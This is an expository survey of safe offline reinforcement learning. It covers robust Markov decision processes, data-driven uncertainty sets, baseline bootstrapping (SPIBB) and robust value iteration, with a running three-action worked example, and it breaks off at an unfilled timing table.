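# Robust Markov decision processes and baseline bootstrapping for safe batch reinforcement learning

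## Improving a working policy from a fixed set of records

Safe batch reinforcement learning tries to improve a decision rule already in use, using only existing records and with very little risk of making the rule worse. Reinforcement learning searches for a rule for choosing actions over time that collects as much reward as possible, and most of its algorithms learn by trial and error. The batch version, which most researchers now call offline reinforcement learning, allows no further trials. The learner receives a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, usually with the rule that produced them, and has to return a new rule that goes straight into service.

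This situation is common. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, mention online marketing, inventory control, health informatics and computational finance. They observe that a manager will not usually let an untested policy run without some guarantee of how it compares with the current one. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, add cases where a mistake lasts, because a crop or a clinical treatment may take years to show its result, or because software on many separate devices is hard to patch quickly.

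Two families of methods address the problem, both in response to the same failure of the obvious approach. One mainly uses robust Markov decision processes to plan for the worst model that fits the data. The other, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), follows the old policy wherever there is little data.

### States, actions and return

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of repeated decisions. It has a set of states $s$ (for example, how much stock is in a warehouse), a set of actions $a$ (how much to order), a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

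A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. The policy already in use is the baseline, $\pi_b$. Following a policy produces rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the discounted return is their weighted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.60. The performance $\rho(\pi, M)$ of a policy in an MDP $M$ is its expected return from the starting state. If no reward exceeds $R_{max}$ in absolute value, the largest absolute return $V_{max}$ is at most $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20R_{max}$ at $\gamma = 0.95$.

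When $P$ and $R$ are known, finding the best policy is a routine computation. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'),$$

where $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$. Policy iteration, one of the classical dynamic programming methods, computes these values for the current policy, switches each state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until nothing changes.

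### The estimated model and Basic RL

In the batch setting $P$ and $R$ are unknown. The learner has a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Write $N(s,a)$ for the number of times action $a$ appears in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ for the number of those times that led to $s'$. The estimated model takes the frequencies at face value:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)},$$

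with $\hat R(s,a)$ as the average reward on record for the pair. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood model. Basic RL, as Laroche and colleagues name it, finds the best policy for the estimated model as if that model were exact. Several familiar algorithms amount to the same thing: in a finite MDP, Q-learning that replays a fixed dataset until it converges ends at the same policy as dynamic programming on the estimated model.

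A small example shows what goes wrong, and we will use it for every method that follows. A single decision among three actions leads to success (reward 1) or failure (reward 0). Action u is the usual choice, m is less common, and r is rare.

| Action | Times tried | Successes | Estimated rate | True rate | Baseline probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| m | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
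| r | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

No learner has access to the column of true rates, which gives the baseline a true value of 0.76 × 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.65 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.607. Basic RL compares the estimated rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, and chooses r every time. It predicts a success rate of 0.75 but gets 0.40, about a third less than the baseline.

This can happen by ordinary chance. An action that succeeds 40% of the time succeeds at least three times in four tries with probability 0.18.

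### Why planning finds the errors

The estimate for r is unbiased, so over many datasets it would average 0.40, but picking the maximum of several estimates introduces optimism. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest unbiased estimate should expect it to do worse than estimated, because the top option is disproportionately likely to have a lucky error. The same holds for whole policies. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the strong claim that in finite samples, only a pessimistically biased evaluation of policies can reduce the optimism of the estimated maximum.

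Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, made the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates exact. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its estimate, let $x^*$ be the truly best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x \big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \big) \;+\; \sup_x \big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \big).$$

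The first term is small if at least one good option has an estimate that is not much too low. The second term is the largest overestimate of any option, so a single large overestimate makes it large. In the running example, the first term is −0.10 and the second is 0.35, the overestimate for r. Their sum, 0.25, is exactly how much Basic RL loses compared with always playing m.

Buckman and colleagues also give a more extreme case. Out of 1,000 actions, one succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials on record. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and have one trial each. At least one of these bad actions almost certainly succeeded in its only trial, which makes its estimated success rate 100%. The learner therefore chooses a bad action despite overwhelming evidence that the good one is excellent, and more data on the good action would not help.

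An MDP with many states can easily offer more than a thousand options, because each option is a whole policy. A grid of 25 cells with four moves in each has $4^{25}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{15}$. Laroche and colleagues ran Basic RL on a grid of this size and found that it learned catastrophic policies fairly often, at times even from very large datasets. They traced these failures to actions that the baseline takes very rarely. Some state-action pairs appeared only once or twice, so the estimated model there was far from the truth, and the planner chose routes that looked good only because of these errors. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks are like this, since good policies are scarce and the data leave most policies uncertain. Their claim is a judgement rather than a theorem, but it seems reasonable for records that come from a single habitual policy.

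State-action pairs with no record need some default. Laroche and colleagues tried assigning them the highest possible value, with awful results, and settled on the lowest. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, disable such actions. Both fixes avoid actions with no record, but they still treat a single lucky record as fully reliable.

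Basic RL has only a weak guarantee. Petrik and colleagues proved that, with known rewards, its loss against the truly optimal policy is at most $2\gamma R_{max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest error in the estimated transition probabilities of any state-action pair. At $\gamma = 0.95$ that factor is 760 times the largest reward, while no policy can lose more than 40 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore useful only if every pair's error is below about 0.05, including the pairs that the baseline rarely visits. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) note that even on very small tasks the dataset is almost always missing at least one pair.

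### What safe policy improvement promises

Safe policy improvement replaces "find the best policy" with a more modest demand. If $M^*$ is the true environment, the new policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\big( \rho(\pi, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta \big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the allowed loss and $\delta$ the failure probability. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\zeta = 0.02$, the new policy is guaranteed with 95% confidence to be at most 0.02 worse than the baseline. The baseline satisfies this condition even when $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are both zero, so the condition alone does not require improvement. A method must also find a better policy when the data allow.

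Behind this definition stands the percentile criterion, which comes from Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. The learner starts from a probability distribution over models given the data, and looks for the policy with the best return that it can promise with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \max_{y}\, \{\, y : \Pr\left[ \rho(\pi, M) \ge y \right] \ge 1 - \delta \,\}.$$

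Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, explain the choice of $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0$ maximises the worst case, $\delta = 0.5$ maximises the median, and a small value such as 0.05 is common. They see two practical advantages over maximising the average. Model error is less likely to make the policy fail catastrophically, and the people in charge know from $y$ what they can count on. If $y$ is too low, they can collect more data or try something else.

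In the running example, suppose that before seeing any data every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely, for each action separately. After the data, the rate that each action exceeds with 95% probability is about 0.54 for u, 0.59 for m and 0.34 for r, so the criterion selects m among the three pure choices. Choosing the highest Bayesian average would also select m, but only narrowly, because the prior lowers the average for r from 0.75 to 0.67, against 0.69 for m. If all four trials of r had succeeded, its average would be 0.83 and it would have the highest average, but its 95% figure would be 0.55, so the criterion would still select m.

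Safe policy improvement compares a policy with the baseline instead of with a fixed number $y$. Under the same assumptions, always playing m is at least as good as the baseline with probability about 91%, and falls short by no more than 0.02 with probability about 96%. At $\delta = 0.05$, switching to m is therefore safe with $\zeta = 0.02$ but not with $\zeta = 0$. The probability that always playing r is at least as good as the baseline is a little over 60%.

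Optimising the percentile criterion takes a few lines of arithmetic when there is only one state, but it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Practical methods therefore replace it with something easier, such as a worst case over a set of plausible models, and much of the difference between them is in how much is lost by this substitution.

### Two misleading words

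"Safe" here means protected against a new policy that is estimated to be better than the baseline but performs worse. Laroche and colleagues list several meanings of safety in reinforcement learning, including the ability to interrupt an agent and exploration in hazardous surroundings, but address only uncertainty about the model's parameters. If the baseline drives a vehicle into a ditch once in fifty trips, a new policy that does the same can still count as safe in this sense. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) make this criticism of SPIBB in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, because SPIBB assumes that the baseline is safe and puts no lower bound on how safe the result is. They add a shield, a separate mechanism that removes actions with too high a risk of reaching states marked as unsafe.

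"Bootstrapping" had two technical meanings before SPIBB introduced a third. In statistics, it means resampling the dataset with replacement to see how much an estimate varies. In temporal-difference reinforcement learning, it means updating one value estimate using another. In SPIBB, baseline bootstrapping constrains the new policy to copy the baseline's probabilities on state-action pairs with too few observations.

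### Reliability and average performance

The policy an algorithm learns from a dataset depends partly on chance, because another run of the same baseline would have produced a different dataset and perhaps a different policy. To measure how much performance varies, researchers use simulated environments whose true dynamics they know. They repeatedly generate a dataset, train a policy, and record its true performance. Laroche and colleagues did this 100,000 times for their small problems.

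The experiments measure average performance by the mean over all runs, and reliability by the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The 1%-CVaR is the mean performance of the worst 1% of runs, which is the worst 1,000 in an experiment with 100,000 runs.

The average and the 1%-CVaR can differ widely. In the running example, we can redraw the outcomes many times from the true rates, with the counts fixed at 200, 60 and 4. In about 17% of the redraws, r has the highest estimate and Basic RL earns 0.40. In nearly all the others, it plays m or u. Its average is about 0.60, barely below the baseline's 0.607, so it looks almost harmless by that measure alone. Its 1%-CVaR is 0.40, because it plays r in all of the worst 1% of runs.

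CVaR also reflects how far the new policy falls short in the worst runs. The safety condition limits only how often the shortfall exceeds $\zeta$, so an algorithm could meet it at $\delta = 0.05$ and still perform disastrously in one run out of a hundred.

### From robust dynamic programming to SPIBB

Planning against an uncertain model is older than the batch problem. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) complained that practitioners estimated transition probabilities from historical data and then optimised as though the estimates were true, although the optimal policy is quite sensitive to errors in them. He proposed giving each state-action pair a set of possible distributions and choosing the policy with the best worst case. The journal version appeared in 2005. That same year, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain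 Transition Matrices* that, for well-chosen sets, this robustness adds almost no computing time. In their path-planning example, even a crude guess at the amount of uncertainty gave a much better worst-case travel time.

Petrik and colleagues added a baseline to improve on, which neither work had. They sought the policy with the largest improvement over the baseline in the worst plausible model, evaluating both policies in the same model, and proved that finding it is NP-hard. They also proposed an approximate algorithm and the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), which penalises rarely tried actions. Laroche and colleagues then stopped searching for the largest guaranteed improvement and introduced SPIBB, which runs about as fast as Basic RL and has a proof of approximate safety. A year later, Simão and colleagues extended that proof to the case where the learner has to estimate the baseline from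 the data. Later work has mostly tried to learn more from the same records. For instance, Engelen and colleagues pool observations from different state-action pairs known to share the same underlying probabilities.

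## Building the uncertainty set from the data

Robust methods replace the single estimated model with an uncertainty set, the set of all models judged compatible with the data. If this set contains the true environment, a policy's return in the worst model of the set is a lower bound on its true return. The set should therefore contain the true environment with probability $1-\delta$ and otherwise be as small as possible, since adding models can lower the worst-case return but never raise it.

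### From counts to a set of models

The standard construction, which Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh outlined in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) and Petrik and colleagues spelled out a year later, goes as follows:

1. Count $N(s,a)$ and $N(s,a,s')$ in the data.
2. Compute the estimated probabilities $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$.
3. Choose $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the set misses the true model.
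4. Compute a radius for each state-action pair, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions:

$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\,\log\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}.$$

5. Keep every model that satisfies $\lVert P(\cdot\mid s,a) - \hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1 \le e(s,a)$ for all pairs.

The L1 distance $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ in step 5 is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each next state. It equals twice the probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so it never exceeds 2. With a radius of 0.4, a model can differ from the estimate by moving up to 0.2 of the probability from some next states to others. The distributions within the radius form an L1 ball around the estimate. For a state-action pair with no observations, the ball contains every possible distribution.

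This version assumes known rewards. Laroche and colleagues also let each reward vary by up to $e(s,a)R_{max}$ around its recorded average, which puts an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

### Where the radius comes from

The formula rests on an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. Take one pair with $N$ independent observations, and let $B$ be any group of next states. The L1 distance is twice the largest gap between a group's true probability and its observed frequency:

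$$\lVert P - \hat P\rVert_1 = 2\max_B \big(P(B) - \hat P(B)\big).$$

A distance of $\varepsilon$ or more therefore requires some group to have a gap of at least $\varepsilon/2$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a frequency strays from its probability, limits the chance of this for any one group to $e^{-2N(\varepsilon/2)^2} = e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are $2^{|S|}$ groups, but the empty group and the group of all states never have a gap. Summing over the rest gives

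$$\Pr\big(\lVert P - \hat P\rVert_1 \ge \varepsilon\big) \le (2^{|S|}-2)\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Adding up failure probabilities like this is called a union bound. Petrik and colleagues apply a second union bound across the state-action pairs. If each of the $|S||A|$ balls fails to contain the true transition distribution with probability at most $\delta/(|S||A|)$, the probability that at least one fails is at most $\delta$. Setting the right-hand side above equal to $\delta/(|S||A|)$, rounding $2^{|S|}-2$ up to $2^{|S|}$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $e(s,a)$.

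The proof treats $N(s,a)$ as fixed in advance. In a log of trajectories, the count depends on earlier outcomes, so a fully rigorous proof needs another union bound over the possible counts. This adds a term that grows only with the logarithm of the count, and most papers omit it.

### How much data the formula asks for

With 25 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the logarithm is 24.2 and the radius is about $\sqrt{48.5/N}$. A radius of 2 excludes nothing, so the set starts to narrow only once a pair has 13 observations. Halving the radius takes four times as much data. It reaches 1 at about 49 observations, 0.5 at about 194 and 0.1 at about 4,850.

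Most of the 24.2 comes from the number of states. The $2^{25}$ contributes 17.3, the 100 pairs contribute 4.6, and $\delta$ contributes 2.3. Accepting less confidence therefore has little effect, and raising $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 shrinks the radius by only about 4%. The state term grows in proportion to $|S|$, which becomes a serious obstacle in larger problems.

Rare state-action pairs are the worst affected. Laroche and colleagues report that the largest radius would have been 2 in all their experiments, so any guarantee based on it would be uninformative.

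The running example has only two outcomes, success and failure, so $2^{|S|}-2$ is 2 and need not be rounded up. With three actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the logarithm is $\log(3\times 2/0.1) = 4.09$. Raising the success rate lowers the failure rate equally, so the success rate can differ from its estimate by up to half the radius.

| Action | Times tried | Estimated rate | Radius | Plausible success rates |
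|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 200 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50–0.70 |
| m | 60 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.52–0.88 |
| r | 4 | 0.75 | 1.43 | 0.03–1 |

All three true rates (0.60, 0.65 and 0.40) lie inside their intervals. The interval for r excludes almost no possible rates because r was tried only four times, an uncertainty that Basic RL ignored.

### A separate choice for every pair

Step 5 checks each pair separately, so an imagined adversary who picks the worst model can choose a distribution from each ball independently. A set with this product structure is called rectangular, or more precisely $(s,a)$-rectangular.

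Real systems often violate this independence, because one unknown quantity, such as the reliability of a radio channel, affects many transitions at once. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, constructs a case where the difference matters. In a slightly simplified version, an agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and collects a single reward. In A, it receives 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. In B, it can decline a gamble and receive 0, or accept it and win 1 with probability $p$ or lose 1 with probability $1-p$. The unknown $p$ is the same in both states.

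If the agent accepts the gamble half the time, its expected reward is 0.25 for every value of $p$, because raising $p$ lowers its reward in A by exactly as much as it raises its reward in B. A rectangular set lets the adversary use $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B. The best guarantee then drops to 0, although no real environment could behave that way.

The rectangular set still contains the true model, so its guarantee is valid but weaker. In return, the search for the worst model splits into a small problem for each state-action pair, which makes robust planning practical. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

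### Jumps that nobody has seen

An L1 ball treats all next states alike, whether or not the action could plausibly lead there. In the 25-state grid, a state-action pair with 194 observations has a radius of 0.5. Its ball includes a model that sends the agent to the worst cell in the grid a quarter of the time, even if all 194 recorded moves ended in a neighbouring cell. The data practically exclude this model, because if such jumps had probability 0.25, the chance of seeing none in 194 moves would be below $10^{-24}$.

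The obvious remedy is to restrict the support, the set of next states with positive probability. If the designer knows that each move can reach at most four particular cells, $2^4$ replaces $2^{25}$ in the formula, and a radius of 0.1 requires about 1,940 observations instead of 4,850. The adversary also can no longer choose jumps to cells that the move cannot reach. Behzadian and colleagues encode this knowledge by giving impossible transitions an infinite weight in the distance. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), on planning by tree search, likewise excludes next states with zero probability in the planner's model.

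Prior knowledge of the support preserves the $1-\delta$ guarantee, but inferring the support from the data is riskier. Petrik and Russel inferred it from the data for the Hoeffding sets in their tests in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), treating every transition missing from the dataset as impossible. A transition with probability 0.05 has about an even chance of not appearing in 13 observations. If it leads somewhere disastrous, the restricted set excludes every model that includes that danger, and the guarantee no longer holds.

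### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the largest variance that an outcome between 0 and 1 can have. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance, which is small for events that nearly always or almost never happen. At the confidence level of the running example, and with the variance known, an action with 200 trials and a true success rate of 0.95 has a margin of about ±0.05 under Bernstein's inequality and ±0.10 under Hoeffding's. For action u, with a rate of 0.60, Bernstein's margin is ±0.106, slightly wider than Hoeffding's ±0.101. In practice the variance must also be estimated from the data, which widens Bernstein's margin further.

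Variance-based radii should thus help most where transitions are nearly deterministic. Behzadian and colleagues tried Bernstein versions of their bounds and found little difference in their experiments.

Another option is an exact binomial interval for each transition probability, as in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025). For r, with three successes in four trials, the exact interval at the same confidence runs from about 0.17 to just under 1, which raises the lower end from 0.03. The method assumes only that the trials are independent.

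### Bayesian credible sets

Petrik and Russell also proposed computing the radius from a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over models given a prior and the data. Their method draws many models from the posterior, centres the ball on the posterior mean, and takes the smallest radius that leaves out less than a fraction $\delta/(|S||A|)$ of the draws.

In the running example, a uniform prior on each success rate gives intervals of roughly 0.53–0.67 for u, 0.57–0.82 for m and 0.31–1 for r. These are much tighter than the L1 intervals, but they carry a different guarantee. A set built with the Hoeffding radius contains the true probabilities in at least $1-\delta$ of all datasets that the true environment could generate, whatever that environment is. A credible set contains $1-\delta$ of the posterior probability given the one dataset at hand, so its reliability depends on the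 prior. This dependence is strong for r, which has only four trials.

A good prior can make credible sets far less pessimistic than Hoeffding sets. Petrik and Russell found this on an inventory problem where the prior described the demand well. With an uninformative prior on RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which an agent swims against a current, the improvement was slight.

Credible sets also use a union bound over state-action pairs. With 100 pairs and $\delta = 0.1$, each ball has to cover 99.9% of the posterior. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 models per pair, so the radius at that level would depend on the one or two most extreme draws. For this reason, Behzadian and colleagues consider the approach impractical when there are many states and actions.

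### A guarantee needs less than the whole model

Petrik and Russell tested both kinds of set on a single transition to five states with known values, aiming for guarantees that fail 5% of the time. Neither the Hoeffding guarantee nor the credible-set guarantee failed in any of 200 simulated datasets, which means that both were weaker than they could have been.

They explain the excess as follows. A set that contains the true model gives a valid lower bound for every policy and every value function simultaneously. The user will deploy only one policy, with one robust value function $v$. For the bound on that policy to hold, it is enough that

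$$\min_{p\,\in\,\text{set}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} P^*(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for each pair the policy uses. The set only has to include some distribution that is at least as bad as the truth, as measured by $v$. For a single known $v$, one suitably pessimistic distribution will do, and it need not resemble the true one.

In the running example, the saving arises because success is better than failure, so only the lower end of each interval matters and the whole error allowance can go there. Under the same prior as before, the lower limits are now about 0.54 for u, 0.58 for m and 0.31 for r. The limit for r does not change, because the upper end of its interval was already 1.

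The saving is larger when there are many states. If the designer knows how the states rank by value, but not the values, an error in the expected value depends only on the probabilities of groups of the form "the best $k$ states". There are $|S|$ such groups, instead of $2^{|S|}$ arbitrary subsets, and Petrik and Russell derive the radius $\sqrt{(2/N)\log(|S|^2|A|/\delta)}$. This radius falls to 0.1 at about 2,030 observations in the 25-state case.

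We usually don't know $v$ in advance, because it comes from solving the robust MDP and so depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, therefore works iteratively. It builds the smallest ball that is adequate for a short list of candidate value functions, solves the robust MDP, and checks whether the ball is also adequate for the resulting value function. If not, it adds that function to the list and repeats. The loop may never end, in which case the algorithm can use credible sets for the pairs that still fail the check. In the five-state test, RSVF's guarantee failed in the intended 5% of cases. On the full MDPs, the guarantee was tighter than the alternatives but never failed, so it was still looser than necessary.

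Behzadian and colleagues keep a set that contains the true model but change its shape. They prove that the loss relative to the best percentile guarantee is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest span of any state-action pair's set, where the span is the difference between the highest and lowest expected values within the set. A set can have a large volume and still a small span, so their method gives larger weights in the L1 distance to next states whose values are far from the median, then recomputes the radius to restore the coverage. Across five benchmarks, this cut the guaranteed loss by a factor of 2.8 on average in the Bayesian setting and 1.6 with distribution-free bounds. In the Bayesian setting, the loss fell from 0.60 to 0.25 of the nominal return on RiverSwim, but only from 0.97 to 0.90 on an inventory task.

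Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid building an explicit uncertainty set. For each action, they compute the immediate reward plus discounted future value under every posterior draw and take a low percentile of the results. One of their examples has three possible outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and a posterior that gives the bad outcome an average probability of about 0.05. At 80% confidence, an unweighted credible ball has a radius of 0.277. The worst distribution in the ball gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.18, so the guaranteed return is 0.025. Taking the percentile directly gives 0.17 by their sampling, or about 0.15 by exact calculation.

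They also prove that, with plentiful data, a credible region must be wider in at least one direction than the set their method implies, by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{|S|}$. At 95% confidence with 25 states, that factor is about 3.7. Their experiments measured the return that each policy exceeded in 95% of held-out posterior models:

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest population |
|---|---|---|---|
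| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |
| Credible L1 ball, equal weights | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Credible L1 ball, optimised weights | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Percentile without an explicit set | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |

The differences among the lower three rows on RiverSwim are within the noise. Replacing the Hoeffding set makes a large difference on every task, and on the inventory task most of the remaining gain comes from shaping the ball to the values. These figures depend on the posterior being right, because the test models are also drawn from it.

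### Letting pairs share their data

All the sets so far estimate the transitions of each state-action pair from that pair's own observations, even where the designer knows how the system works. Petrik and colleagues used such knowledge in a battery energy-trading problem. The physics of charging is well understood and only the price is uncertain, so they needed to estimate only the transitions among 10 price levels, rather than those of 1,000 state-action pairs.

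*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) treats a general version of this situation, in which the only unknown is the distribution of a random disturbance such as customer demand. The uncertainty set is a ball around the observed distribution of that disturbance. Ramani proves high-probability guarantees for finite samples whenever the chosen distance satisfies a concentration inequality, as L1 does by Weissman's inequality. The method also works for continuous states.

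Pooling, which Engelen and colleagues use, requires pairs to have the same unknown probabilities. The method in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) requires only a known formula relating those probabilities. In one example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and its chance of success at each position is a known weighted sum of the channels' unknown reliabilities. The data from each position give an interval for that position's sum. Together, the intervals confine the two reliabilities to a small region, which can tighten the estimate even for positions the rover never visited.

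The resulting set is not rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in larger rectangular sets that make the problem easier to solve. On a range of standard benchmarks, these sets were still substantially tighter than separate intervals. The method also checks the designer's assumptions. If no values of the unknown quantities satisfy all the intervals, either an event of probability at most $\delta$ has occurred or the assumed formula is wrong. The planner can then return to the separate intervals.

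Other recent work for large problems changes what the set contains. Some methods train several models and plan for the worst one. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) criticises this as over-conservative. Planning for the $k$-th worst model is less cautious but offers only as many levels of caution as there are models, so its method combines the models in a posterior that adjusts the caution continuously. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sets directly from plausible action values, without modelling uncertainty in the transitions.

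## Planning for the worst model in the set

Given an uncertainty set $\Xi$, robust planning looks for the policy with the highest return in its own worst model:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{M\in\Xi}\,\rho(\pi,M).$$

We can read this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy then picks the model in $\Xi$ where that policy earns least. Basic RL is the special case where $\Xi$ contains only the estimated model. If $\Xi$ contains the true environment with probability $1-\delta$, the value of the game is a valid guarantee $y$ under the percentile criterion, though usually not the highest one possible.

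### The robust Bellman equation

When each state-action pair has its own separate ball $\Xi(s,a)$, the best guaranteed value of every state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\Xi(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

Basic RL solves the same equation with the estimated distribution in place of the minimum. Robust value iteration starts from any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new guess, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.95$, 100 sweeps leave at most 0.6% of the initial error. The optimal policy picks the maximising action in each state, so it is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

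This works because, as Grand-Clément explains, the adversary also faces an ordinary MDP once the agent's policy is fixed. The adversary moves through the same states as the agent. Its actions in each state are the plausible next-state distributions, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Because the set is rectangular, the adversary can choose freely in each state, as the agent does, so dynamic programming also finds the worst model.

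The max-min problem is NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits this result to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). Evaluating one fixed policy can be just as hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a traveller who moves among $n$ cities along one-way roads and earns 1 on each visit to the home city. The agent has no decisions to make. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to keep the traveller away from home, but the probabilities of the roads into each city must also sum to 1.

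Under this rule, the traveller gets home within $n$ steps on average. The return therefore cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary can reduce it to this bound only if the network has a tour that visits every city exactly once before returning home. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard. The rule about incoming roads makes the problem hard because it links the choices made in different cities. Without that rule, the adversary could treat each city separately, and the problem would be easy.

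*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes another hardness proof, which encodes an integer program in many linear constraints that link the states. The uncertainty sets in that paper have only a single overall limit on the error, so this proof does not establish hardness for them.

With general sets, a good policy may also need memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the start and chooses again. The two plausible models differ in which action is the good one. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin each time, which guarantees 4.87 at $\gamma=0.95$. A policy with memory can toss a coin once, see where the action led, and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 9.27. A rectangular version of the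 set lets the adversary send both actions to the bad state, so the guarantee drops to 0. Robust planning with rectangular sets is easy partly because it leaves out the value of anything the agent might learn after deployment.

### Finding the worst distribution in an L1 ball

Each sweep has to solve one small minimisation for every state-action pair. For an L1 ball, the following procedure solves it exactly:

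1. Sort the possible next states by their current value $V(s')$.
2. Set a budget of $e(s,a)/2$, the most probability that can move.
3. Take probability from the highest-valued state until it has none left or the budget runs out, then continue with the next highest.
4. Give all of it to the lowest-valued state.

Suppose three next states have values 10, 6 and 0 and estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an expected value of 6.8. With a radius of 0.4, the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the expected value falls to 4.8. This is the largest drop the radius allows, because moving probability between two states lowers the expected value by the amount moved times the difference in their values, and that difference is largest between 10 and 0.

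With a radius of 1.2, the adversary can move 0.6 of the probability. It moves everything from the best state and another 0.1 from the middle state to the worst state, leaving an expected value of 1.2. At a radius of 1.6 or more, all the probability is on the worst state. Each additional 0.1 of radius lowers the expected value by 0.5 until the best state is empty, then by only 0.3 until the middle state is empty too.

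Sorting dominates the running time, which is of order $|S|\log|S|$ per pair, compared with $|S|$ for an ordinary update. A general-purpose linear programming solver could also do each minimisation, but its worst-case running time grows as $|S|^{4.5}$.

*Partial Policy Iteration for $L_1$-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) extends the fast approach to weighted L1 distances, like those Behzadian and colleagues use to shape their sets. Unequal weights complicate step 4, because moving probability to the worst state may use so much of the budget that moving it to a slightly better state with a lower weight does more damage. The algorithm therefore starts at radius zero and follows the worst distribution as the radius grows. Only two probabilities change at a time, one falling and one rising, so each step takes little computation.

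They timed 200 sweeps with this algorithm and with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on two problems. The inventory problem has many actions and many possible next states. The cart-pole problem, in which a moving cart must balance a pole, has two actions and few possible next states.

| Problem | States | Gurobi | Specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
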